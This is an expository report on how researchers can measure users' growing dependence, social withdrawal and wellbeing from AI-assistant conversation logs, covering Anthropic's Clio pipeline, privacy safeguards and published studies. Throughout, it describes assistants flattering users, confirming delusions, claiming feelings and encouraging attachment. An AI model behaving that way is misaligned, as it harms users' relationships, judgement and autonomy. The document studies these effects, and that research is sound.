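# Measuring long-term dependence and wellbeing among users of AI assistants when only conversations are logged

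## What has to be measured

People use general-purpose AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude mostly for work and information, and sometimes to talk about their own lives. The companies that run these assistants have begun to publish research on this emotional use. They usually take a large sample of conversations, have a language model label each one, and report totals. Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025), for example, started from about 4.5 million conversations and classed 2.9% as affective, meaning driven by an emotional or psychological need, as in counselling, coaching, interpersonal advice or companionship.

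The worry about such use is mostly about changes in a person over weeks or months, which totals of this kind don't capture. A person may come to lean on an assistant more and more, see less of other people, or grow more depressed or anxious. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Measurements*, call such effects longitudinal, meaning that they become more pronounced, or only surface, as the interaction goes on. Finding them takes different evidence from a count of conversations, and much of that evidence lies outside the chat.

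### Three kinds of change

Growing reliance is probably the hardest to define, because relying on a useful tool is normal. A fairly clear sign of excessive reliance on factual or practical help is that the user accepted output that was wrong or harmful. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) points out that emotional support has no equivalent test, since a threshold on amount would require somebody to decide how much support from an AI is too much. The paper instead focuses on the quality of the reliance, specifically whether it has become compulsive, exclusive or autonomy-reducing.

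Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) apply a graded version of the idea to single Claude conversations in *Who's in Charge?*. At the lowest grade, the user treats the assistant as one resource among many and functions normally without it. The middle grades are habitual checking, then distress when the assistant is unavailable. At the highest grade, the user cannot get through the day without it. The upper grades come close to emotional dependence, in which a user relies on the assistant for emotional support so much that its absence causes distress or impairs daily life.

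On this view, a person's reliance has grown when they move up such a scale and stay there. The movement may begin to show within weeks. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) report a randomised trial in which 2,028 UK adults talked to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. Each week, participants rated how sad they felt when the conversations ended. Their sadness rose by about two percentage points a week, but the final week, when they were about to lose access, accounted for the rise.

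Nobody depends on an assistant before having one, so if the baseline is the first day of use, every regular user's reliance has grown. A fairer baseline is how the person handled the same problems before having the assistant or, if that isn't known, how much they relied on it once the novelty had worn off.

Social withdrawal is a sustained fall in a person's contact with other people. It has to be measured against that person's own usual level, since someone who has always seen friends twice a month has not withdrawn. A single week of low contact is weak evidence of withdrawal, because exams, flu or a new baby can temporarily reduce anyone's contact. A study therefore needs either months of follow-up or a comparison group observed over the same weeks.

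A study also needs to measure how much time people spend with others, not only how they feel about it. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had people discuss personal matters with an AI over three weeks. Those who got a sycophantic version, which actively affirmed their views, reported less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions than those who got a neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The researchers found no significant difference in the time the two groups spent with others. Dissatisfaction might well come before withdrawal, but a study that measured only satisfaction could not show whether anyone had withdrawn.

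Worsening mental health means that symptoms such as low mood or anxiety have increased and stayed higher, as judged by a clinician or a validated questionnaire. Mood at the end of a chat is a separate measure. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people felt slightly better after a conversation with models steered to be warm and friend-like than with models steered to be cold and formal, but after a month the warm models had produced no discernible benefit to emotional or social health. Even a month may be too short to detect a change. People also often turn to a chatbot when things are going badly, so a baseline taken during an unusually bad week will make almost any later measurement look like recovery.

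These harms can occur separately. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 active ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants, assigning some to stop for two weeks and the rest for one day. The two-week group became less lonely relative to the one-day group, by about a tenth of a standard deviation, and had more in-person contact. The study found no significant effect on emotional state or broader psychological wellbeing, so measuring only general wellbeing would have missed both changes.

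### One user over six months

Ruth, an invented user, opens an account in January, when she sees friends about three evenings a week. She asks the assistant how to answer a prickly message from her manager and gets good advice. In February she brings it a quarrel with a friend. The assistant takes her worry seriously, offers two possible explanations for the friend's silence and suggests that she phone. By April she is talking to it most nights. Its replies are still kind and sensible, and she ends several chats by writing that she feels better. By the end of June she sees friends about once a fortnight. She never mentions this to the assistant, because nothing they discuss prompts her to.

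Anyone who graded these conversations one at a time would give them all good marks and miss the fall from three evenings a week to one a fortnight, which no single conversation shows.

A conversation-level analysis classifies each conversation separately and counts conversations, not people. If such a study sampled any of Ruth's hundred or so chats, they would appear as unconnected items among millions. A user-level analysis links each person's conversations so that the results describe people. The choice of unit can change the results considerably. Anthropic's 2.9% is a share of conversations. When Kirk and colleagues surveyed their participants before the trial, 33% said they had turned to AI for company, social contact or emotional help in the previous twelve months, and 4% did so daily. The definitions and populations differ, so the ratio of the two studies' figures is not meaningful,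 but they suggest that a fairly large share of people can have a kind of conversation that is rare among all conversations.

Anthropic's study used Clio (since renamed Anthropic Insights), a system that summarises and groups conversations without staff reading them. Anthropic acknowledged that it had done no user-level analysis and had no longitudinal data, which made emotional dependency difficult to study. Because of privacy restrictions, Sharma and colleagues could also analyse only single transcripts.

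Time is a separate issue from linking. A cross-section samples people at one time, while longitudinal data measure the same people repeatedly. A cross-section taken in June could include a woman who talks to an assistant most nights and sees friends once a fortnight, but it could not distinguish her from someone who has lived contentedly like that for ten years. Mitchell and colleagues give a similar example using chats. A user who raises signs of mental health trouble ten times in one conversation may just be curious about the subject, whereas the same ten signs over ten weekly sessions may point to something more serious, even though the amount of text is about the same. OpenAI, writing in 2026 about how ChatGPT handles sensitive conversations, also describes risk that "only becomes clear over time", because signals can be spread across messages or hidden in ordinary ones.

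Putting Ruth's linked chats in date order would show the nightly habit building up in spring, but not what was happening with her friends. Logs hold on-platform evidence, such as messages, timestamps and ratings. Off-platform outcomes happen to the user outside the chat, and somebody usually has to ask about them. This is one reason OpenAI's 2025 research on affective use combined automated analysis of nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions with user surveys, and included a separate controlled study.

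Mitchell and colleagues warn that a user who never voices a psychological state may still be in it, so a log without signs of distress doesn't show that a user is well. A person's social life can also change when their chats aren't emotional. In the deactivation experiment by Zhao and colleagues, 84.4% of participants named productivity as their most frequent use, and relationships or personal reflection came up in only 3.2% of the conversations collected. A filter for affective conversations would have discarded nearly all of these conversations.

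The closest real counterpart to Ruth's six months is a panel study, which surveys the same people several times without assigning what they do. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform for chatting with AI personas, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People with stronger and more sustained social engagement with chatbots reported lower wellbeing, a link statistically explained mainly by less time with others in person. But the analysis took in-person time only from the follow-up survey, so it had no baseline for measuring withdrawal. It shows that more engaged users saw less of other people, but not that they had come to see less of them.

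### Behaviour, use and outcome

Many arguments about whether assistants harm people mix up different kinds of claim. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) distinguishes three things that such claims can be about. System behaviour is what the assistant does, such as repeatedly endorsing the user's account of events. An interaction pattern is how the person uses the assistant, such as asking for advice more often. A user outcome is what happens to the person, such as becoming less satisfied with human relationships. Li, Jiang and Liu say that measures of one can inform the others but are "not interchangeable".

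Ruth's case shows why, since the assistant behaved well from January to June while her pattern of use and her contact with friends both changed. Other combinations are also possible. An assistant may flatter a user who takes no notice, and a user may double their hours with the assistant because of a new job.

Companies mostly hold evidence about how their assistants behave. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that, across a range of mental-health topics, ChatGPT's responses fell short of the behaviour it wanted 65% to 80% less often than before. This is useful evidence about responses, but finding out whether any user's symptoms eased requires data on users. Sharma and colleagues mainly rate a conversation's potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, because the transcript usually ends before anyone can see whether it did. For example, someone who follows bad advice and regrets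 it may never come back to tell the assistant.

Patterns of use are also a poor substitute for measuring outcomes. Zhao and colleagues found that people who spent more time with AI each day did not gain more from giving it up. Having held a ChatGPT account for longer, however, predicted a larger drop in loneliness. Participants reported both measures themselves, so the contrast needs replicating, but a company that looked for harm among its heaviest daily users might have checked the wrong group.

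Researchers also can't infer the cause of a bad outcome from the outcome alone. Li and colleagues note that if a user becomes isolated, the assistant may have contributed, the user may have turned to it because of the isolation, or both. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) describes earlier research which found that people often turned to AI companions because they were lonely, and that continued use could then disconnect them further from offline relationships.

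### Approval, heavy use and harm

All this matters more because there are decent reasons to doubt that an assistant serves people well just because they rate it highly and return to it. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions drew thumbs-up ratings at a higher rate than average. In an experiment separate from their three-week study, Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three styles of AI and choose one to continue with. A majority, 54.6%, chose the sycophantic style, which lowered satisfaction with other people in the three-week study.

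Continued use is open to the same doubt. Psychologists separate "liking" an experience from "wanting" to repeat it, because a person can want something more without liking it more. Kirk and colleagues tracked both in each participant over a month and found that 23.0% wanted the AI more while liking it less, which they read as a signal of dependency forming. Anyone judging by retention alone would count these people as satisfied customers. The pattern is only a signal, though, since it is based on the direction of four weeks of ratings and not on a diagnosis.

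Treating heavy use as the harm is the opposite error. In the same classification, liking and wanting the AI increased together in the largest group, 45.2%. Li and colleagues observe that an assistant can change people for the better, for example by easing their loneliness or building their confidence, and they ask that any assessment name the adverse outcome before calling a change harmful. Problematic use is a narrower term for use that is compulsive or interferes with the rest of a person's life, and hours alone don't establish either. If Ruth had stopped seeing friends because she was nursing a dying parent, and the nightly chats had helped her through it, her log might look almost the same.

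To tell these two Ruths apart, a researcher would first read the logs to learn how the assistant behaved and what she brought to it, and then link her conversations to see how her use developed. The researcher would next measure her life outside the chat, ideally from before the habit took hold, and then test for cause by comparing how she fared with how she, or people like her, would have fared without the assistant. The researcher must also protect her privacy throughout, which gets harder at every step because a record good enough to show that Ruth has withdrawn from her friends also contains intimate information about her. Li and colleagues want far more research of this kind, but they warn that it must not become a justification for unlimited surveillance.

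## How Clio works and what each privacy step discards

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) introduced Anthropic's Clio and compared it to Google Trends, which reports on web searches in aggregate. They particularly wanted to find uses and abuses that nobody had thought to look for. Clio's research results don't keep each person's conversations together, which isn't necessary for that purpose. Most of the steps also discard something else that a study of a person over time would need.

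### From conversations to clusters

Clio starts from a random sample of conversations. For the published 2024 results, the sample came from Claude's Free and Pro plans and excluded business customers. The main analysis covered one million conversations from eight days in October 2024. For some analyses, the researchers sampled conversations at random, which gives short and long ones the same chance of selection. For others, they sampled Claude's replies at random and kept the conversations containing them, which favours long conversations.

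Both methods sample text rather than people, so they seldom yield a usable series of conversations from any one person. If a study samples 1% of conversations from a single week, and a user has seven that week, the chance that it includes two or more of them is about 1 in 500. Anthropic (2026) now samples some conversations every day for its Economic Index, a series of reports on Claude's economic effects. Those daily samples could show that requests for sleep advice peak at around 5 a.m., but not whether the same people are awake night after night.

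Researchers can also filter the sample before the analysis begins by having a model answer a yes-or-no question about each conversation. The 2024 study did this to find chats about US politics. In a study of emotional use, such a filter would remove a user's ordinary requests, which may be the best sign of how much of the day they spend using the assistant.

Clio then extracts attributes of each conversation, which Anthropic calls facets. Ordinary code can compute the simple ones, such as the number of turns. For the others, a language model reads the conversation and answers a fixed question about it, such as what the user was asking for overall. In 2024 that model was Claude 3 Haiku, a small and cheap model, and its instructions limited open-ended answers to two sentences.

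The model reads one conversation at a time, so it can judge whether Ruth seems upset in a chat in April, but not whether she is more upset than she was in March. A two-sentence summary also leaves little room for an aside. When Anthropic staff compared 200 summaries with the original conversations, they judged 96% of them accurate, and the main failure was that summaries of long conversations on several topics left some of the topics out. If Ruth had mentioned, halfway through an hour's work on a cover letter, that she had stopped seeing her friends, the summary would probably have left that out.

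Clio next turns each summary into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. It then groups the embeddings with k-means, a standard algorithm that starts with k provisional centres, assigns each summary to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of the summaries assigned to it, and repeats until the groups stop changing. The algorithm looks for centres c₁, …, cₖ that make Σᵢ minⱼ ‖xᵢ − cⱼ‖² small, where xᵢ is the embedding of the i-th summary. There can be many thousands of clusters. Anthropic keeps the exact numbers secret because an abuser could use them to work out how much coordinated activity would escape notice.

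K-means groups conversations by similarity of subject, so it separates one person's conversations whenever they are about different things. Ruth's question about her manager would join thousands of other people's questions about workplace messages. Her quarrel would go into a cluster about friendship, and her April evenings might end up in a dozen others. Clio's interface shows how a cluster's make-up changes over time, so an analyst might notice that late-night conversations about loneliness were becoming more common. The analyst couldn't tell whether more people were having them or the same people were having them more often.

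A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, gives each cluster a short name and a two-sentence description. It works from 50 summaries inside the cluster and 50 from just outside, which help it pick out what is distinctive about the cluster. The description covers what the conversations have in common, so it leaves out how they differ. A cluster about arguments with friends could include conversations from people who made up the next day and from people who never spoke to the friend again.

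Finally, Claude sorts the clusters into a hierarchy of increasingly broad categories, because thousands of clusters are too many to browse. In the paper's worked example, a thousand clusters are grouped into a hundred categories and then into ten, and processing 100,000 conversations costs an estimated $48.81. The hierarchy discards little information useful for studying individuals beyond what clustering already discarded, but it can hide a small, worrying cluster under a bland heading.

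### The four privacy layers

Clio's designers added four protections to this pipeline. They accepted that any one could fail and relied on the others to catch what it missed.

Privacy protection begins with the summaries. The model's instructions forbid phone numbers and all proper nouns, including names and locations, so a friend Ruth names in the chat becomes "a friend". The summary still shows what kind of problem she had. But even someone who knew that two summaries were both hers couldn't tell whether they described one friendship slowly failing or quarrels with two different friends.

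Clio next applies an aggregation threshold, keeping a cluster only if it contains a minimum number of distinct accounts and a minimum number of conversations. Without the account minimum, one person with hundreds of chats on an unusual subject could fill a cluster alone. To apply this minimum, Clio has to link each conversation to an account, but the research results leave out that link and count only conversations.

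Thresholds also limit how finely researchers can divide the data. To study worsening, they might isolate people whose use rose over three months while their mood fell, but every added condition leaves fewer accounts in the group. The limit will probably tighten, since Anthropic plans to raise the minimums substantially after an outside privacy audit in 2026.

Claude is again instructed to omit private information when it writes the cluster descriptions. Tamkin and colleagues define private information broadly enough to cover small groups, such as a village of a hundred people or a business of fifteen. Earlier steps should already have removed individuals' names, so this one mainly discards local detail. If heavy use were causing trouble at one school, for example, the description couldn't name the school.

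The last protection is an automated audit. A model rates each cluster's name and description from 1 to 5 for privacy, and Clio removes any that score below 3. A score of 3 means the details might narrow identification to a few thousand people. The audit tests whether a description could identify somebody, not whether its subject is sensitive. One example in the model's instructions, about a user's severe suicidal thoughts and self-harm, gets the top score because nothing in it points to a particular person. Clio can therefore show that people discuss suicidal thoughts with Claude, but not how any of them were a month later.

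### How Anthropic tested it

To test whether Clio identifies topics correctly, the researchers created 19,476 synthetic chats whose topics they already knew. They chose 20 broad topics, and Claude generated narrower subtopics and then full conversations in 15 languages. Clio summarised and clustered the chats, then assigned each cluster to one of the 20 topics. It placed 94% of the chats correctly, compared with 5% for random guessing, and accuracy was above 92% in every language.

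On another 19,488 synthetic chats about harmful subjects, accuracy fell to 84%. Tamkin and colleagues think this was partly due to Claude's evasiveness on such subjects, which affected the analysis and made the synthetic chats worse. Some of the categories also overlapped.

This is good evidence that Clio can sort conversations by topic, although chats invented by a model are probably tidier than real ones. The test set consisted of separate conversations with no real users, so it provides no evidence about whether Clio can track individual users across conversations.

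The privacy test used 5,000 real conversations. An automated auditor gave about 10% of the raw conversations a score of 1 or 2, meaning that it judged them to contain private information. After the summary step, about 1.5% scored that low. Nearly all the final cluster descriptions scored 5, a few scored 4 and none scored lower. The researchers had checked the auditor on 1,237 examples, about half of them with fictional private details inserted, and it classified 98% correctly. These results concern ordinary use, and Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) later reported in *CLIOPATRA* that automated auditing in a local copy of Clio was unreliable against a deliberate attack.

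Neither test measured whether Clio can judge how a user feels. *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”*, Anthropic's August 2026 guidance for outside researchers who had used Clio in a pilot, notes that the published accuracy figures came from questions about topic. The 2024 team had not validated questions about the user's emotional state or Claude's behaviour, so Anthropic asks researchers not to cite the figures to support results from such questions.

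Of the judgements the team checked, the closest to an emotional one was a safety score from 1 to 5, on which conversations involving possible self-harm rate a 4. The model's scores ranked 200 conversations in much the same order as human scores did (rank correlation 0.84). But the score measures how concerning a conversation is, and half of the 200 came from chats Anthropic's safety tools had already flagged. A model could therefore do well on this test and still be poor at recognising ordinary low mood.

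The guidance also warns that if a question requires an answer for every conversation, Claude will supply one even when the conversation contains no relevant evidence. In Anthropic's invented example, the question asks for each user's attitude to running. Claude might decide that someone who wants book recommendations dislikes running, because reading is a stationary activity. Similarly, if asked how lonely each user seems, Claude could infer loneliness from a request for help with a spreadsheet. Anthropic recommends allowing a "nothing notable" answer, or first selecting relevant conversations with a separate classifier.

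Claude also tends to describe conversations as worse than they are. The 2024 instructions told it to slightly prefer clusters that clearly describe harmful behaviour, which helps investigators find abuse but makes minor problems sound serious. The guidance gives the example of a cluster description that calls agreement with a user "uncritical sycophancy". Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in its account of the pilot that such errors are hard to catch because nobody reads the underlying chats. It withheld all results for one question from a University of Oxford group because it strongly suspected that bad wording had produced misleading clusters.

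For these reasons, Anthropic strongly advises against treating clusters as "precise measurements of how often a behavior occurs". Cluster sizes are unreliable even when the descriptions are fair. Two runs on the same data produce different clusters, and small differences in Claude's wording can split one topic across several clusters. Anthropic now also merges some clusters that are too small to pass the threshold, which can put unrelated activities under one description. Each conversation goes into a single cluster, although about 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics. To estimate prevalence, Anthropic recommends sorting conversations into fixed categories with a classifier and using the clusters to illustrate each category. This avoids the instability of the clusters, but the resulting percentage is still a share of conversations, and the classifier needs its own validation.

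### Limits and the lack of a formal guarantee

Clio would have limits even if every step worked perfectly. It analyses only conversations, and Tamkin and colleagues state that it can't show how these translate into actions or effects in the world. They recommend combining it with user surveys and assessments of real-world impact. They also warn that Clio misses rare patterns, even very consequential ones, because it reports only what recurs across many conversations. Their example is a single case of extreme misuse. A user whose decline takes an unusual form would be just as easy to miss. Clio also can't prove that something is absent, so the lack of a cluster describing growing dependence isn't evidence that nobody is growing dependent.

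Clio's privacy protections are supported by testing rather than a mathematical guarantee. Its designers considered two such guarantees, k-anonymity and differential privacy. K-anonymity requires each person's released record to look the same as those of at least k − 1 others. Differential privacy uses random noise to make a published result almost equally likely whether or not any one record was in the data. A procedure M is differentially private if, for any two datasets x and x′ that differ by one record and any set of possible results E, Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ. Smaller values of ε and δ mean stronger privacy.

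Tamkin and colleagues judged both difficult to apply because Clio produces "rich textual descriptions". Adding noise to a count is easy, but there is no obvious way to add it to a sentence. If a model writes the sentence after reading 50 summaries, it is hard to put a limit on how much the wording depends on any one of them.

In *Urania*, Google researchers Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem by keeping the conversations from the model that writes the descriptions. Their system forms the clusters with a differentially private version of k-means. Another model then picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list, and the system adds noise to the keyword counts. The writing model receives only the most frequent keywords, so its descriptions can't reveal more than the noisy counts do. The descriptions are also less detailed, since a handful of keywords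 contains much less information than 50 summaries.

Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) applied the method to 2.1 million conversations with Google's Gemini in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, a study of image generation. With ε at most 0.04 and δ at zero, adding or removing one conversation could change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^0.04, or about 4%.

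However, the guarantee covers a single conversation, not a person. For somebody with a hundred conversations in the data, the limit is a hundred times as large, ε = 4, which allows a factor of about 55. This is a worst case, not an estimate of actual leakage, but the formal protection is still weakest for the most frequent users, whom a study of dependence would most want to include.

### The exception for safety

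For safety investigations, Anthropic uses a version of Clio that can link results to individual accounts. It switches off the aggregation thresholds and the cluster audit, and allows only a small number of authorised staff to see the results. Anthropic's plain-language post *Clio* (2024) says the company's Trust and Safety team can start from a cluster whose name suggests a violation and then review the accounts behind it. Anthropic reported in 2024 that it took no automatic action based on clusters alone.

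One of these investigations began with a large cluster in which many accounts were asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules. Investigators recognized the abuse only when they examined the accounts and found they were working together, and Anthropic removed them. Ruth's conversations also look fine individually, and the problem shows only in the pattern across them. But her pattern is in one account over several months, so finding it would take a different analysis of the same linked data.

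Research is under a different rule. In its help page *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, Anthropic promises that research will focus on aggregate patterns, "never analyzing any specific individual or customer's behavior". So the main barriers to using Clio to study users' wellbeing over time are purpose and policy, not technology. The policy has a serious justification, because people may confide less in an assistant if they think its maker is tracking their mood. Even without the policy, Anthropic would need a validated way to judge emotional state and some measure of life outside the chat to produce a good study.

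Anthropic has already linked information about people to their conversations in its research on work. In March 2026, it used account sign-up dates to compare newer users with those who had joined at least six months earlier (Anthropic, 2026). For its June report, it linked about 9,700 people's survey answers to as many as 20 of each person's sessions, using what it describes as privacy-preserving methods. The survey asked about matters such as job security, pay and skills. Even if it had asked about loneliness, it would not have shown whether anyone was becoming lonelier, because Anthropic invites a new set of users each month (Anthropic, 2026).

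## What studies of single conversations have found

Despite these limits, AI companies have learned a fair amount about emotional use and a little about dependence by classifying conversations one at a time.

### How common emotional use is

Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025) describes the methods of a June 2025 study that drew on 4,459,238 conversations from 6 to 18 April 2025. A small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, first identified conversations that were mainly for producing content, such as a blog post or a short story. The researchers excluded these because they wanted conversations in which people talked with Claude about their own lives. The model then checked the rest for six affective types, and could choose more than one: counselling, coaching, interpersonal advice, companionship, romantic roleplay and sexual roleplay. Roleplay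 counted only if the user had sent at least four messages. This left 131,484 affective conversations, or 2.9% of the total.

Most of these were interpersonal advice or coaching. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations. Romantic and sexual roleplay made up less than 0.1%, which Anthropic attributes to training Claude to discourage such roleplay.

The 2.9% seems reasonable as a count of what the researchers defined. Three people labelled 100 conversations that users had agreed to share, and their labels for affective type matched Claude's 84.3% of the time. In a separate sample, the six types covered 86% of the conversations that Claude classified as emotionally significant. Many of the others were requests for medical information or dream interpretation, which the researchers had deliberately excluded. The exclusion is defensible, but someone who asks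 about their symptoms every night out of anxiety would not be counted.

The appendix also reports that the sample averaged at most 1.15 conversations per user in each affective category. Anthropic includes this figure to show that a few heavy users did not drive the results. At least 85% of the users in each category therefore appeared only once, so linking the sampled conversations would have revealed very little about how anyone changed over time.

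A later Anthropic study sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept only one per user, which left about 639,000. Around 6% of these asked for personal guidance, according to the University of Michigan, for example on whether to take a job or leave a relationship. Because heavy users are counted only once, the percentage is closer to the share of users who ask for guidance. But the filtering also removed the repeat conversations that could have let researchers observe the same person more than once.

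Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that the lack of linked or longitudinal data made emotional dependency hard to study. Its study also left out extreme patterns of use. Anthropic has since examined how the wellbeing of about 2,000 Claude users relates to their AI use (*Wellbeing and AI use*, 2026).

### Mood from the start of a chat to the end

The 2025 study also found that people's language became slightly more positive during a conversation, but this does not establish that Claude improves wellbeing.

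The researchers took conversations with at least six user messages and had Claude 3.5 Haiku rate the sentiment of the user's first three and last three messages on a five-point scale. They converted the ratings to numbers from −1 (very negative) to +1 (very positive) and subtracted the first score from the second. The average change was slightly above zero in coaching, counselling, companionship and interpersonal advice. The most common result was no change, and large swings in either direction were rare, so few users expressed a much worse mood at the end of the chat than at the start.

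A small rise could have causes other than emotional benefit. Anthropic points out that people may describe a problem at the start and discuss it in more neutral language later. The six-message minimum also excludes anyone who stopped sooner, perhaps because the chat was making them feel worse.

The ratings cover only tone. The model is instructed to ignore the subject under discussion, so a user who writes of feeling peace at the thought of death counts as positive. This rule is consistent for measuring tone but would be dangerous for measuring wellbeing. Anthropic tested the ratings on film reviews and tweets, which are not much like a person talking through their troubles. Accuracy ranged from 92.4% on a positive-or-negative test to 67.6% with three options.

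Ruth was seeing less and less of her friends, but the chats she ended by writing that she felt better would still have raised the average. Anthropic says it can't claim lasting emotional benefits from the result. Such conversations might even encourage dependency, since people have a reason to come back to a chat that reliably makes them feel better.

### Signs of dependence and distorted judgement

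Sharma and colleagues examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They asked whether each one could lead the user to believe something false (reality distortion), adopt value judgements that weren't their own (value judgement distortion), or act against their own values (action distortion). In a severe case of reality distortion, the assistant might confirm a user's delusion about a government plot.

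A cheap model screened out conversations in which distortion was unlikely, such as coding help. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each type of distortion. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of human ratings. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the scale has only four levels. A classifier that rated every conversation mild would be within one level of the human rating unless that rating was severe.

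Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Anthropic's summary gives rates of about 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion, compared with under 1% of those on software development.

Sharma and colleagues also rated conversations for four "amplifying factors", which may make distortion more likely: treating the assistant as an authority, attachment to it, reliance on it, and the user's vulnerability. About 1 in 150 conversations showed mild reliance and 1 in 2,500 showed severe reliance.

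In the cases described as severe reliance, people consulted Claude over 40 to more than 300 exchanges in a conversation, about matters ranging from legal problems to whether to shower or eat first. Some worried about reaching message limits. Across the moderate and severe cases, most users seemed to have some human support and used Claude to fill the gaps. In about a quarter of these cases, human support was absent, estranged or rejected.

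Some people describe themselves as severely dependent on an assistant, but how many users are in that position is much less clear. Sharma and colleagues chose the four factors partly because they can be seen in a single transcript, so their measure is better at detecting dependence that people put into words. A user who writes that they can't get through the day without Claude gets the highest grade, while one who opens it forty times a day with short practical questions might get the lowest grade every time.

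The study's closest measure of harm is what the researchers call actualised distortion, where the conversation contains signs that the user had taken on a false belief or acted against their own values. They found actualised reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations and actualised action distortion in 0.018%. Some users ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. Others sent a romantic interest or relative a message that Claude had drafted, and regretted it immediately.

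Sharma and colleagues think these rates are probably lower bounds, because the evidence has to appear in the same conversation and people who regret acting on advice may not return to say so. Most users who had adopted false beliefs still expressed belief in them rather than regret, and people who don't realise they have been misled can't report it.

This is a good argument about missed cases, but false alarms would make the estimate too high. The estimate of 0.048% amounts to about 720 of the 1.5 million conversations, while about 7,200 had moderate or severe potential for reality distortion. If the classifier wrongly detected an adopted belief in just 5% of those 7,200, it would have made 360 mistakes, which is half of the 720. The published confidence interval, 0.045% to 0.052%, reflects only the sample size and does not account for such errors.

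The researchers also looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. They used rated conversations because Anthropic keeps ordinary ones for only a limited period. The share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose, especially after May 2025, but the researchers couldn't determine why. Users may have become more willing to disclose problems, or different people may have started leaving ratings. Claude may also have made fewer basic mistakes, so that complaints about them made up less of the sample and troubling conversations made up more. Any of these changes could have raised the share without any individual becoming more dependent.

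Users gave higher than average approval to conversations with the potential for distortion, but lower than average approval when they had apparently acted on Claude's help and regretted it. Users who had adopted false beliefs remained satisfied. A rating given during a conversation can therefore be a poor guide to what the same person will think after acting on the help, and follow-up might capture that later view.

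Sharma and colleagues could study conversations only in isolation, so they ask for user interviews, analysis of several sessions together, and randomised trials. Anthropic says its safeguards work mainly on individual exchanges and may miss patterns that develop over time, which gives a practical reason to study users as well as conversations.

### Counting people by the week

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, showed signs of potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Its definition of emotional reliance includes exclusive attachment at the expense of real-world relationships, wellbeing or obligations, which is close to emotional dependence. ChatGPT had over 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% would be about 1.2 million people.

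This weekly estimate is more useful than a share of conversations, but it doesn't show whether the same people are affected from one week to the next. If the figure stayed at 0.15% for a year and the total number of users didn't change, the same 1.2 million people might show signs of attachment every week, or as many as 62 million people might each do so for a single week. The first would be a chronic problem in a small group, and the second a passing state in about 8% of users.

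Dependence is also hard to measure because it is rare. OpenAI says that small differences in measurement can significantly change its estimates, and that it tolerates some false positives to catch enough real cases. It compares this to screening for a rare disease, where even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. If, to use invented numbers, 0.1% of users were dependent and a classifier caught 80% of them but wrongly flagged 0.07% of everyone else, the measured rate would be 0.15%, and nearly half of the people flagged would not be dependent.

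OpenAI warned that later figures might not be comparable with these, because its definitions and methods would change. In November 2025, it reported early measurements of emotional reliance in live use in the system card for GPT-5.1 (the document describing the model's safety tests). OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 900 million but gave no new estimate of how many showed emotional reliance. OpenAI says its 2026 work on risks that become clear only over time has so far focused on self-harm and harm to others.

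### Studying the assistant's side

A transcript shows everything the assistant wrote but only part of the user's life. In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) therefore use detectors, developed at Microsoft, that label only the assistant's replies. The detectors look for eight behaviours that could plausibly contribute to psychological harm.

Four of these are claims by the assistant that it is conscious, has lived a human life, has a body or feels emotions. In the others, it says it wants company and asks the user to stay, presents itself as a substitute for human relationships, promises always to agree with the user, or helps the user invade somebody else's privacy.

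The best detector works in two stages. A simple statistical classifier picks out replies that might contain one of the behaviours, and a language model checks only those. Averaged over the eight behaviours, 86% of its detections on a human-labelled test set were correct, and it found 76% of the real cases. Nearly all the training labels came from language models, and one person supplied the human ones. All the detectors tested did comparatively badly on claims of emotion, which were among the behaviours they flagged most often in real conversations.

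The researchers then applied the two-stage detector to 6,237 replies in 705 conversations from DelusionEval, a collection of chats from a study of delusion-linked behaviour. It flagged at least one behaviour in 14.9% of these replies, compared with 1.5% of replies in a random sample from WildChat, a broad collection of conversations with older OpenAI models.

In DelusionEval, the same behaviour also tended to appear in consecutive replies. To measure this, Akpinar and colleagues calculated a ratio for each behaviour:

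lift = P(behaviour in the next reply | behaviour in this reply) ÷ P(behaviour in any reply)

A lift of 1 would mean that a behaviour was equally likely in a reply whether or not it had appeared in the previous one. The measured lifts ranged from about 3.6 for claiming emotions to 7.3 for encouraging attachment, excluding privacy violations, which were too rare to analyse. Different behaviours also appeared in the same reply far more often than expected by chance.

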